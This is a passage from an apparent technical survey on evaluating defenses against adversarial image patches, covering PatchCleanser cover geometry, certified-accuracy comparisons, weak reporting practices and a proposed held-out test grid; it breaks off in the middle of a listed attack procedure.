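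The proof in *PatchCleanser* follows the three steps. Suppose an image passes the check and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one cover hides the patch completely, and the classifier gives the correct label under that cover, so the labels in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because one of the second covers hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority, and the cover that hides the patch passes step 2 because the rest of the image is clean.

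### Cover size and stride in a small image

The covers depend on the patch size that the developer assumes. For an image n pixels wide, an assumed patch p pixels wide and k covers along each axis, the stride s between covers and the cover width w are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and w = p + s − 1.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 5×5 patch on images 32 pixels wide. With k = 6, the stride is ⌈28/6⌉ = 5 and each cover is 9 pixels wide. Along each axis, the covers span pixels 0–8, 5–13, 10–18, 15–23, 20–28 and 23–31, so a 5-pixel patch always fits inside one of them.

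A 6-pixel patch that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 9. The first cover misses pixel 9, and the second misses pixel 4. The same happens for patches that start at pixels 9, 14 and 19, so 4 of the 27 possible starts fail on each axis. In two dimensions, no cover hides the whole patch at 200 of the 729 positions, or 27%.

The guarantee against 6×6 patches then no longer holds for any image, because the attacker can choose one of those positions. Accuracy may hardly change, since the best cover leaves only a thin strip of the patch visible, but there is no proof that the strip is harmless.

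A patch's shape matters as well as its area. The guarantee holds for any patch that fits inside a 5×5 square. A 3×8 rectangle has 24 pixels, one fewer than the assumed patch, but it fits under a cover at only 12 of the 25 starting positions along its longer side. A 2×10 strip has 20 pixels and does not fit under any cover. Two 2×2 patches in opposite corners of the image total eight pixels, but no single cover hides both.

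On ImageNet, for a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, the covers are 64 pixels wide and placed at a stride of 33 pixels. At 4% of its possible positions, a 33×33 patch isn't fully hidden by any cover. The two patches take up 2.04% and 2.17% of the image, so describing the threat only as "a 2% patch" doesn't specify the largest patch the guarantee includes.

### Certified accuracy at the usual sizes

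Researchers usually certify defenses against one square patch that covers 1%, 2% or 3% of the image on ImageNet, and 0.4% or 2.4% on CIFAR10. These patches are roughly 22, 32 and 39 pixels on a side in a 224×224 image, and 2 and 5 pixels in a 32×32 one. The main empirical tests use larger patches, which cover 5% of the image in ImageNet-Patch and 6.25% in the tests by Rao and colleagues, so no certificate at the usual sizes applies to them.

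Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) introduced the first certified patch defense in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. *PatchGuard* (2020) followed with classifiers in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The figures for the two oldest defenses come from the comparison in *PatchCleanser*. The two newest defenses use a vision transformer.

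| Defense | ImageNet, 1% | 2% | 3% | CIFAR10, 0.4% | 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | – | – | – | 51.9 | 30.8 |
| *PatchGuard* | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| *PatchCleanser* | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| *CertMask* | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

The last row, for CertMask, needs caution because the paper doesn't prove that the method's vote returns the correct label. CertMask uses a single round of covers, arranged so that k of them (six in the main results) hide any patch of the assumed size. If the predicted labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The paper's four theorems prove only that enough covers hide the patch.

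Suppose there are 100 covers, and six of them hide the patch and give the correct label. If the patch produces the same wrong label under 93 of the others and fails under the remaining one, the correct label appears seven times instead of six, and the rule returns the wrong label. A certificate has to exclude such cases.

Two of Lyu and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile. They report a certified accuracy of 62% with covers 120 pixels wide, but 66.8% against patches 130 pixels wide, which need even larger covers. Until someone proves that the voting rule is safe, 62.1% is a better reference than 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet.

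### Misjudged sizes, unknown shapes and second patches

PatchCleanser also reports certified accuracy for larger patches, 46.1% for 64×64 pixels and 20.5% for 112×112. It recomputes the covers for each size, so these results don't show how a defense built for small patches handles large ones. Accuracy falls as patches grow because the classifier has to be right with more of the image hidden under two covers, up to 16% for a 32×32 patch and up to 65% for a 112×112 patch.

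Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy. The certificate depends only on the covers, so a developer who assumes a 64×64 patch gets a certified accuracy of 46.1% even if the real patch is 32×32, about 16 points less than with the right assumption. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

The paper has no experiment with an underestimated size. It only warns that one would undermine the robustness.

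For unknown shapes and for two patches, the developers ran tests on 500 images from each dataset:

| Declared threat | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One square, 2% | 63.2 | 91.2 |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8 | 76.6 |

The rectangles range from strips one pixel wide to a 22×22 square, but six sets of covers are enough for all of them. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, because 6 × 84 exceeds the allowed 502 pixels. Covers made for a 12×83 patch therefore hide every rectangle in that range.

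Not knowing the patch's shape lowers accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet. If the shape is known, it may have little effect on accuracy, since *PatchGuard* reports that its provable accuracy depends mostly on the number of patch pixels and that it works as well for rectangles as for squares. That defense also needs an estimate of the shape in advance.

To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser uses pairs of covers instead of single covers, and it certifies an image only if the model predicts the right label under every combination of four covers. With a set of 36 covers, that means 82,251 combinations per image, compared with 666 for one patch. Even when the total patch area stays the same, splitting one patch into two squares lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points.

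Losses can be smaller if the guarantee is weaker. PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, meaning the defended classifier still gives the correct label. Certified detection guarantees only that an attack can't change the label without triggering a warning, so an attacker can still force the system to stop answering. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes HiCert, a detection defense. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a total patch area of 1%, HiCert's main certified rates fell by less than 4% when the threat changed from one square to any rectangle or to two squares.

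### Defenses that need the size only for the proof

PatchCleanser needs an assumed size to run at all. In other defenses, the size enters only when the tester calculates the guarantee. In derandomized smoothing, a model classifies many narrow bands of the image separately and the bands vote on the label. As Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, set out, a patch v pixels wide can touch at most

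Δ = v + b − 1

bands of width b. The image is certified if the correct label leads by at least 2Δ votes. With bands 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches up to 50 bands, so the label needs a lead of 100 votes. For a 42-pixel patch it needs 120. The votes don't depend on v, so a tester can work out the certified accuracy at every patch size from one run. The guarantee then shrinks gradually with size, where PatchCleanser's disappears at the first pixel beyond the assumption.

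Yang and colleagues try to estimate the patch size from the attacked image by shrinking the covers until none of them hides the patch. They assume that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. But an attacker could use a weaker patch that works only when most of it is visible. The covers would then shrink past the patch's true size, and the estimate would be too small.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) masks an object detector's input without assuming a patch size. It divides the image in two along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. The detector runs once on the whole image and 120 times with one side of a line blanked. If a line misses the patch, blanking the side that contains the patch removes all of it, whatever its size or shape. The detector can still find an object that extends into the other side. A final step merges duplicate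 boxes in a way that an attacker can't use to delete a good one.

Certification still requires a declared patch size, and Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify against an unlimited attacker. The guarantee also covers only hiding attacks, not appearing attacks. In the main results, an object counts as found if a box with the right label overlaps any part of it.

The table gives certified recall, the share of objects that no patch in the declared set can hide. The patch is a square covering 1% of the image, and the detector is YOLOR. VOC and COCO are standard collections of everyday photographs.

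| Patch position | VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Close to it | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| Overlapping its box | 18.0 | 15.5 |

An attacker who can choose any position will put the patch on the object, so 18.0% is also the result for all positions together. The 58.9% result applies to a much weaker attacker.

With the same settings, Xiang and colleagues varied the patch shape from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide. Recall stayed within 0.1 points for far and close patches and between 16.8% and 21.3% for overlapping ones. When patches grew from 1% to 10% of the image, overlapping ones did more harm, but far and close ones did hardly any more. Tests of unseen sizes and shapes should likewise keep the defense fixed while changing the threat.

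Two patches are harder to defend against than one, because removing a patch on each side of an object can also blank the object. Xiang and colleagues therefore combined the blanked parts in pairs. On 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close patches and 5.1% for overlapping patches.

### Comparing certificates with attacks

PatchCleanser correctly classified 77.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images under an attack with 100 steps and one random position, and 69.9% under an attack with 200 steps and ten positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%. The attacker optimized the patches on the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might bring accuracy closer to the certified figure. Some of the gap may also come from images that are safe but that the proof can't certify.

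On traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues measured 74.6% accuracy under attack but only 4.8% certified accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. A cover over the middle of a sign hides the digits or symbol that the classifier needs. With a smaller network, covers at the border led to error rates of about 3% and the four central covers to rates of 50% to 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the certification check.

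Training on images with pairs of covers raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% and its accuracy under attack to 85.7%. The covers were designed for the 2.4% patch size, so a developer who later assumed a larger patch would need new covers and probably new training. The attacks used one random position and targeted the undefended model, so the 74.6% accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness. The 4.8% certified accuracy doesn't prove that the uncertified images are vulnerable.

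Following this work, empirical testers could declare the full set of masks before the test and report the worst case for each image, separately for each size, shape and number of patches. Declaring the set would let readers see how small a sample of ten random positions is, since a 32×32 patch has 193² = 37,249 possible positions in a 224×224 image.

Certification can't replace these tests, even for the declared masks. The proof assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, but a sticker can cast a shadow that changes those pixels. Certified accuracy can also be high on average but low for some classes. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's ranges from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens.

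The most useful missing experiment is an adaptive attack on PatchCleanser with patches larger than it assumes. A first version using ImageNet-Patch would take little effort. When the masks are made for a 32×32 patch, a single mask fully covers an unrotated 50×50 square at only 26% of the square's possible positions. How well the defense works at the other 74% can only be determined by testing.

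## Reporting practices that hide poor generalization

Each benchmark described so far covers only part of the threat grid. The "Re-optimized?" column refers to patches made against the defended model.

| Benchmark | Sizes | Shapes | Position rule | Number | Re-optimized? | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 8×8 in 32×32 (6.25%) | square | fixed, random or searched, never central | one | yes | position rule |
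| ImageNet-Patch | 50×50 in 224×224 (5%) | square | random, away from the border | one | no | 12 of 15 models |
| PatchMap, by Kimhi and colleagues | 50×50, 25×25 and 10×10 in 224×224 (5%, 1.2%, 0.2%) | square | every second pixel | one | no | no patch defense tested |
| REAP | 10×10 and 10×20 inches | square, rectangle | on the sign | one or two | yes | unclear, training size not given |
| APRICOT | fixed in each photograph | fixed in each photograph | fixed in each photograph | fixed in each photograph | no | 54 of 60 patterns |
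| APDE, by Zheng and colleagues | not stated for hiding attacks | square, rectangle, circle, irregular | on each person | one per person, up to three in one test | only in a separate test | two attack methods, in one experiment |
| Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik | 5% to 25% | square, eyeglass frame, stickers | fixed or random | one or several | yes | attack method, shape, size |
| Zhang and colleagues, size test | edge of 0.2 to 0.3 box diagonals | square | on each person | one per person | both ways | sizes above the usual one |
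| PatchCleanser | 1% to 3% in the main test | square, rectangles in one test | every position | one, two in one test | the proof covers all patterns | nothing outside the declared set |

### Seven defense papers from 2025 and 2026

The same columns also apply to papers that propose a defense. The seven papers below came up in keyword searches for recent work on patch defenses and had freely available text. They are a convenience sample, so they can show that a practice occurs in current research but not how common it is.

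*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that blurs the parts of an image that most influence its label. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster way to make patches and uses those patches to train a detector.

In the table, a dash leaves the point open, while "not stated" means that the paper doesn't give it.

| Paper | Size in training or setup | Test sizes | Shape | Position | Number | Re-optimized? | Held out |
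|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Filtered-ViT* | – | 1% to 4% per patch | square | corners | one to four | – | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | same as in the test | 1% to 3% on ImageNet | rectangle of known size | every position | one | no attack, claims a proof | nothing |
| *PBCAT* | half of a square with an edge of 0.28 box diagonals | edge of 0.2 box diagonals, whole outfits | square, clothing | on each person | one per person | yes | clothing |
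| Mehrotra and colleagues | no training, tuned on the test sizes | 1%, 2%, 3% | not stated | not stated | one | no | nothing |
| Lee and colleagues | not stated separately | 64×64 pixels | square | random | not stated | yes | new patterns |
| Kumar and Agarwal | 50×50 in 224×224 (5%) | same | square | random | one | no | nine of ten patterns |
| Saxena and colleagues | 5×5 in 32×32 (2.4%) | same | square | all in the proof, one at random in the attack | one | no | nothing |

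Three of the seven papers test one kind of patch at several sizes. Of these, Lyu and colleagues give the defense the correct size each time, and Mehrotra and colleagues chose their settings using the same three sizes they tested. *PBCAT* tests on adversarial clothes much larger than its training patches, but the clothes also differ from the patches in shape and attack method.

### Testing only at familiar sizes

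Testing a defense only at the training patch size cannot distinguish one that works at any size from one that fails just above that size. For example, face classifiers trained on rectangles lost most of their protection at 1.6 times the training edge length.

Some developers describe their defense as independent of patch size, which can make a size test seem unnecessary. Mehrotra and colleagues do so because their method works without locating the patch. It breaks the classifier's internal activity into recurring patterns called concepts, ranks them by their effect on the prediction, and blurs the pixels where the top two are most active. The share of pixels blurred for each concept is adjustable and defaults to 5%. The table gives robust accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for several values of this share.

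| Pixels blurred per concept | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61.9 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| 4% | 88.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| 5% | 94.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| 10% | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

With 2% blurred, accuracy falls by almost ten points as the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image. The blur percentage therefore seems to act somewhat like an assumed patch size. The default of 5% is high enough for the three sizes tested, but accuracy might fall in the same way with patches of 5% or 10%. Adding a column of results for a larger patch would show whether it does.

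Sizes are also hard to compare when a paper gives only pixels or an unclear ratio. Lee and colleagues made patches of 64×64 pixels and write that the patches occupied a proportion of 0.25 to 0.30 of the image. The patches cover 25% to 30% of the image if this proportion refers to area, but 6% to 9% if it refers to edge length. A 64×64 patch pasted unchanged into a 640×640 image would cover 1%.

*PBCAT* also gives inconsistent patch sizes for one of its tests. The paper gives the patch's area as 1% to 5% of the box and its edge as "1/5√2" box diagonals, which could mean 0.14 or 0.28. Neither edge length allows the full range of areas, because a square patch would have at least 4% of the box's area with the shorter edge and at least 16% with the longer one.

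*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the patch in PatchCleanser's main test more clearly, as a square that covers 2% of the image's pixels and can be placed anywhere on it.

### Averaging over positions

Suppose a tester puts a patch at 20 positions on every image, and the classifier survives each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its average robust accuracy is 95%. The share of images that survive all 20 positions is

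0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so an attacker who can try all 20 positions succeeds on 64% of the images.

If a defense averages 95% robust accuracy over 20 patch positions, its worst-case robust accuracy (the share of images that survive all 20) can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how much the failures at different positions overlap. It is 95% if the same 5% of images fail at every position, and 0% if every image fails at exactly one position.

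For cases in between, give each image its own survival probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b and a mean of 0.95. Fragile images then tend to fail at many positions and sturdy ones at few. The correlation between the outcomes at two positions on the same image is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), and the expected share of images that survive k positions is

(a/(a + b)) × ((a + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)).

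For k = 20 this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Average robust accuracy (%) | Survive all 20 positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 83 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

In practice, a patch's outcomes at different positions are far from independent. In PatchMap, the 50×50 "plate" patch fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images at a random position and on 84% at the most effective position. If the outcomes were independent, trying 20 positions would fool it on more than 99.9% of images, yet thousands of positions failed to fool it on 16%. The 36% in the example is therefore probably too pessimistic for most classifiers.

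Twenty neighboring positions are also a much weaker test than 20 spread across the image, because neighboring positions usually give similar outcomes.

A worst-case evaluation can also assume more damage than any real attack could do. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes a certified defense for classifiers that give an image several labels. One of its evaluations combines the result at the patch position that removes the most correct labels with the result at the position that adds the most false ones. These positions can differ, so a single patch may be unable to do both kinds of damage. The paper correctly describes the combined score as a theoretical lower bound.

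The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. In APDE, PAD and NAPGuard swap places depending on whether the ranking uses the mean or the minimum.

### Changing several things at once

REAP's largest patch condition doubles both the area and the number of patches, so either change could explain its effect. *Filtered-ViT* varies the number and size of patches over seven setups. If the sizes are whole percentages, a full grid of one to four patches at 1% to 4% each would have 16 combinations, with total area ranging from 1% to 16% of the image. Comparing one 4% patch with four 1% patches would fairly test the effect of number, while testing size would require keeping the number fixed.

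The attack method also needs its own column, even when the mask stays the same. *IAP* (2025) proposes a method for making patches that are hard to notice and compares it with other attacks against six defenses. The new attack succeeded every time against Segment and Complete, while the best of the others succeeded 11.6% of the time. Testing only the older attacks would have made this defense look strong.

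When a paper changes size and method together, testing the old method at the large size would separate their effects.

### Reused patches and short attacks

Testers often make patches for the undefended model and reuse them on every defense. A high score may then mean only that the patches don't transfer, as with MobileNet on ImageNet-Patch.

Zhang and colleagues used real clothes to measure how much an attack's success depends on which detector it was made for. An adversarially trained Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 5.47% of frames when the clothes were made for the undefended detector, and in 76.56% when they were made for the trained one. Against the LGS filter, clothes made for the undefended detector succeeded in 28.12% of frames, but clothes optimized jointly on the undefended detector and two defended ones succeeded in 82.81%. The jointly optimized clothes succeeded at least 64.84%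 of the time against each of the nine defenses tested, so one shared set of patches can replace nine separate attacks with less work.

Reused patches can be enough to prove that a defense fails. With either NAPGuard or Segment and Complete, the detector failed exactly as often as it did undefended on all four sets of clothes, including 96.09% of the time on the set made for the undefended detector. An attack made for either defense could hardly have raised that rate much.

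Reusing the training patches is an even weaker test. After Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on their patches, attack success with those same patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. To their credit, they also report that success was 58.8% when they ran the attack again on the trained detector. That result supports a gain of only about three points, but they conclude that the training significantly improved the detector's inherent robustness.

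A re-optimized attack can still be too weak if it stops early. One of Rao and colleagues' classifiers had 18.1% error after 100 attack steps and 57.2% after 1,000. Mehrotra and colleagues report neither the attack method nor the number of steps. They cite the undefended classifier's 0% accuracy as evidence that their attacks are effective, but they had kept only images on which the attack fooled that classifier, so a weak attack would also produce 0%, just on fewer images. The share of images they kept would be more informative.

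### Targeted success and patch detection

On ImageNet-Patch, targeted success did not reflect most of the damage to the Engstrom model. Kumar and Agarwal's VGG-16 results have a similar gap. The patches lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 46.5%, but attack success was only 11.7%. Kumar and Agarwal don't define attack success, but a figure this low is consistent with targeted success.

Patch-detection scores also don't measure how detection affects performance on the underlying task. Kumar and Agarwal's best detector was about 80% accurate on unseen patterns, but they don't report how well a classifier would perform with the detector in front of it.

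If a detector with 80% accuracy has the same error rate on patched and clean images, it flags 80% of patched images and 20% of clean ones. A system that rejects every flagged image then loses a fifth of its clean images. If only one image in 1,000 has a patch, the detector raises about 200 false alarms for each patched image. A different threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more patches through. A developer can't tell from the 80% accuracy whether any threshold would be acceptable.

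For defenses that remove the patch, the equivalent mistake is to report only how well they locate it. In APDE, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected people better overall.

### The occlusion control

An occlusion control splits the loss from a patch into two parts. If A is accuracy, the total loss is

A(no patch) − A(adversarial) = [A(no patch) − A(control)] + [A(control) − A(adversarial)].

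The first bracket is the loss from covering pixels with the control patch, and the second is the extra loss from the adversarial pattern. Neutralizing the pattern can reduce only the second.

Lee and colleagues define attack success as the share of objects that the detector misses, which includes objects it would miss anyway. Their results show how much this can change how effective an attack appears. The table adds the miss rate without a patch, calculated from their recall figures. The noise condition appears to be a patch of random noise, though their description is slightly ambiguous.

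| YOLOv5 detector | No patch (%) | Random noise (%) | Adversarial patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 52.5 | 62.1 |
| After training, old patches | 39.2 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| After training, new attack | 39.2 | 17.8 | 58.8 |

Before training, about 40 of the 62 points were unrelated to patches, about 12 came from noise, and about 10 came from the adversarial pattern. This split is rough because the recall figures may come from different images or a different confidence threshold.

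The control results after training are also a problem, because the detector seems to miss far fewer objects with a noise patch than with no patch. Covering an object shouldn't make it easier to find. Perhaps the test images overlapped with the training images, or the detector treated a patch as a sign of an object, as DINO may have done on REAP. *PBCAT* warns of the second effect and varies the patch's position within the object's box to reduce it. Either explanation would make the 16.2% poor evidence of robustness.

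The control images also have to pass through the defense, because a defense can damage harmless images. With random clothing textures, Zhang and colleagues measured an AP@0.5 of 63.67% for an undefended FCOS detector, 29.60% with Segment and Complete, and 91.56% for an adversarially trained FCOS. Much of the adversarially trained detector's advantage over the undefended one in such scenes could therefore come from being better at finding people in unusual clothes rather than from resisting an attack.

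Testers should also choose the control's content with care. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), on a defense for robots that act on camera images, includes a test with an ordinary picture of a robot gripper. In one attack setting, the robot completed 46.8% of its tasks with an optimized patch and 30.4% with the gripper picture. In another, it completed 26.0% with the patch and 4.4% with the picture. The picture did more harm than the optimized patch, but it is not a neutral control because the robot may mistake the gripper for its own hand. A plain gray patch of the same size would show how much of the loss came from covering the view.

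That paper includes another control, which replaces the detector with exact information about when the patch is present. Success with the gripper picture was 50.0% and 31.8%, close to the 46.4% and 33.6% with the real detector. Better detection would therefore have helped little, and most of the remaining failures must have other causes. But the researchers had trained the detector on the same gripper picture, so the result doesn't extend to unfamiliar patches.

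### When a simpler test is enough

Simple tests take less computing time. Lee and colleagues needed 49.4 hours on one graphics card to make a single patch with the usual method. At that rate, a grid of 20 cells would take about six weeks for each defense. Their faster method took 4.5 hours per patch, or 2.1 hours when it used fewer images at a time, but average attack success fell from 66.9% to 60.0% and 57.9% respectively. Twenty patches at 2.1 hours each would take less than two days. A grid might take longer than that, because their method continues from the previous patch instead of starting again for each one. Still, limited computing time is a better reason to test fewer cells than to never re-optimize the patch.

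Fixed patches also make results comparable. Kimhi and colleagues chose ready-made patches so that others could reproduce their sweep exactly and so that changes in the pattern wouldn't be confused with changes in position. This is a good argument for using fixed patches to study position on one model, but a weaker one for using them to compare defenses, since how well a patch transfers varies between models.

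Adjusting a baseline to make a comparison fair can introduce new problems. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced the number of masks in PatchCleanser from six to three because their own defense isn't given the patch size. If this means three along each axis, each mask for a 32×32 patch grows from 64 to 96 pixels wide and hides 18% of the image instead of 8%. Their 4.8-point lead at the 2% patch size may partly reflect this change. A row with PatchCleanser's normal settings would show whether it does.

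Realism is a third reason to limit a test. *Filtered-ViT* uses small patches because flaws in X-ray images usually take up little space. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody naturally carries a board much larger than their body, so they use clothing to get a large attack area. These arguments justify leaving out cells that can't occur in practice, as long as the developer's claim excludes them too.

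The argument that physical attacks are usually weaker than simulated ones is less convincing when it replaces a physical test, because defenses can rank differently in the two settings. *PBCAT* relies mainly on simulation on the grounds that a defense that does well there should do at least as well in reality. That may hold for overall scores, but against the jointly optimized clothes of Zhang and colleagues, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defenses in simulation and only the fifth highest with real clothes.

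The next table lists when each practice is acceptable and the smallest addition that would expose the problem when it isn't.

| Practice | Acceptable when | Smallest addition to the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only at the training size | the developer claims robustness at that size only | a column for a patch with 1.5 times the edge length, re-optimized |
| Averaging over positions | the attacker can't choose or retry the position | the share of images correct at every tested position, with the number of positions |
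| Changing size, number and method together | the aim is to test one specific real attack | a row that changes only one of them |
| Reusing patches made for an undefended model | the test is a first screening, or the reused patches already break the defense | a column with patches re-optimized against the defense |
| Stopping the attack early | the developer is only choosing between early versions | a row with ten times as many steps |
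| Reporting targeted success only | only that one wrong label would do harm | robust accuracy |
| Giving pixels without area fraction | the image and object sizes are also given and don't vary | the share of the image and of the object, in the column heading |
| Reporting patch detection only | people check every flagged image and can handle the false alarms | task accuracy behind the defense, on clean and patched images |
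| Omitting the occlusion control | accuracy with the patch is close to accuracy without it | a row for a plain gray patch with the same masks |

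## What a standard held-out test would include

None of the benchmarks above systematically holds out patch size, shape, position and number. Most of the parts needed for such a test already exist in research on other kinds of attack, so the protocol below uses them where possible.

### ImageNet-UA and RobustBench as models

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests classifiers on attacks absent from their training. It has six attacks at six strengths each, including warping the image and covering it with fog or snow. Developers are asked not to train on any of them.

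A standard test would report scores on seen and held-out attacks separately, because training can raise one while lowering the other. One study trained networks against an attack that changes every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Raising that amount from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale increased the network's score against the same kind of attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but reduced its mean score on six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

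Each of these scores divides a network's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy achieved by networks trained against that attack. This puts weak and strong attacks on one scale, but it requires training the reference networks first. A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks and leaves eleven others for tuning. None of the eight is a patch attack. The closest to one is among the other eleven and changes only the pixels inside gray bars laid across the image.

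An average over attacks can hide a near-total failure against one of them. One adversarially trained network averaged 22.3% accuracy on the eight attacks, but scored 47.9% against a wood-grain pattern and 2.5% against colored polygons.

RobustBench, the leaderboard whose test images ImageNet-Patch uses, is a better model for how to run a standard test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe testing submitted models themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images where earlier attacks failed to fool the model. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. The researchers named adversarial patches and attacks unseen in training as candidates for future leaderboards.

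RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they aren't robust. These rules don't suit patch defenses, many of which would break at least one. For example, DIFFender is random, and gradients can't pass through a hard decision about which pixels to blank.

They also test each model on the kind of attack it was trained for, and they criticize an earlier benchmark for doing the opposite. This is reasonable if the score is meant to check the developer's own claim. Kang and colleagues object that attackers don't limit themselves to the attacks a developer expected. A test can address both concerns by reporting scores on expected and unexpected attacks side by side, without averaging them.

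*VanillaBench* (2026) adds scores for ordinary models to RobustBench, whose leaderboard lacked them. A patch test likewise needs to include scores for the undefended model.

The published guidance on attacks is harder to turn into a fixed procedure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that most proposed defenses soon turn out not to work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard can therefore set a minimum attack, but someone still has to design an adaptive attack for each defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends starting that design only after the developer has fully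 specified the defense, and creating a new attack after any later change.

The table separates published practice from the new parts of the proposal.

| Part | Published practice | New in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Kaufmann and colleagues bar developers from using the test attacks | a list of every mask and attack used in training or tuning |
| Grid | Zhang and colleagues vary size alone | the same for shape, position and number, then balanced combinations |
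| Attack | Croce and colleagues combine a standard attack with adaptive ones from outsiders | new patches in every cell, with a stopping rule |
| First check | Pintor and colleagues supply ready-made patches | ready-made patches for every cell |
| Occlusion control | Pintor and colleagues test random patches | a gray patch in every cell, with the attack's masks |
| Coverage limit | Kaufmann and colleagues ask people to label attacked images | a limit on how much of the object a patch may cover |
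| Scores | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the best attack for each image | the gap between seen and held-out cells, after subtracting occlusion |

### Declaring what the defense has seen

Before the test, the developer freezes the defense and lists every patch size, shape, count, position rule and attack method used to build it. The list has to include those used for tuning. *PBCAT* apparently used its held-out attacks for tuning.

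A defense's declaration of its training data also has to include the data used to train any components it reuses. For instance, a defense built on NAPGuard inherits the T-SEA patches in NAPGuard's training set. A certified defense already declares its set of masks, so the tester can concentrate on masks outside that set.

A cell counts as seen if its combination of size, shape and location appears anywhere in the list. Every other cell is held out, and the tester records which of its properties are new. If the size is new, the tester also records whether it falls between the trained sizes or outside their range.

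### The grid

Suppose a developer trained a classifier for 224×224 images on single square patches, 32 and 64 pixels wide, at random positions at least 16 pixels from the border. The grid for this defense could have the following levels:

- Total area: that of a square 32, 48, 64 or 96 pixels wide, which is 2.0%, 4.6%, 8.2% or 18.4% of the image.
- Shape: square, circle, or rectangle four times as wide as it is high.
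- Position rule: random and at least 16 pixels from the border, random and closer to the border than that, or searched over the whole image.
- Number: one, two or four patches that share the total area.

The 48-pixel square tests interpolation. The 96-pixel square tests extrapolation, since it is 1.5 times as wide as the largest patch used in training, and it is near the point where Feature Norm Clipping stopped helping. The shapes have equal area, so a failure on the 128×32 rectangle can't come from covering more pixels than the 64×64 square. Four 32×32 squares also have the same area as one 64×64 square.

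The tester starts with one 64×64 square away from the border as the reference cell and changes one property at a time. That takes

1 + (4 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 10 cells.

Each of the other nine cells changes only one property, so the tester can trace a drop in accuracy to that property. The tester then tests combinations of changes, because a defense may handle a patch that is larger or near the border but fail on one that is both.

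### Attacks that fit the cell

The test starts with ready-made patches because they take little compute to run. For each cell, the organizers optimize a few patches on undefended models and publish them, and the tester runs the defense on them once. As with ImageNet-Patch, only a low score is conclusive, because a defense that withstands these patches may still fail against patches optimized against it. In a test by Kaufmann and colleagues, one ConvNeXt network kept 67.7% accuracy against attacks made for a ResNet-50, but only 12.2% against attacks made for itself.

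The tester then makes new patches for the defense in every cell:

1. Choose ten positions for each image. At each one, optimize a new patch for 100 steps.
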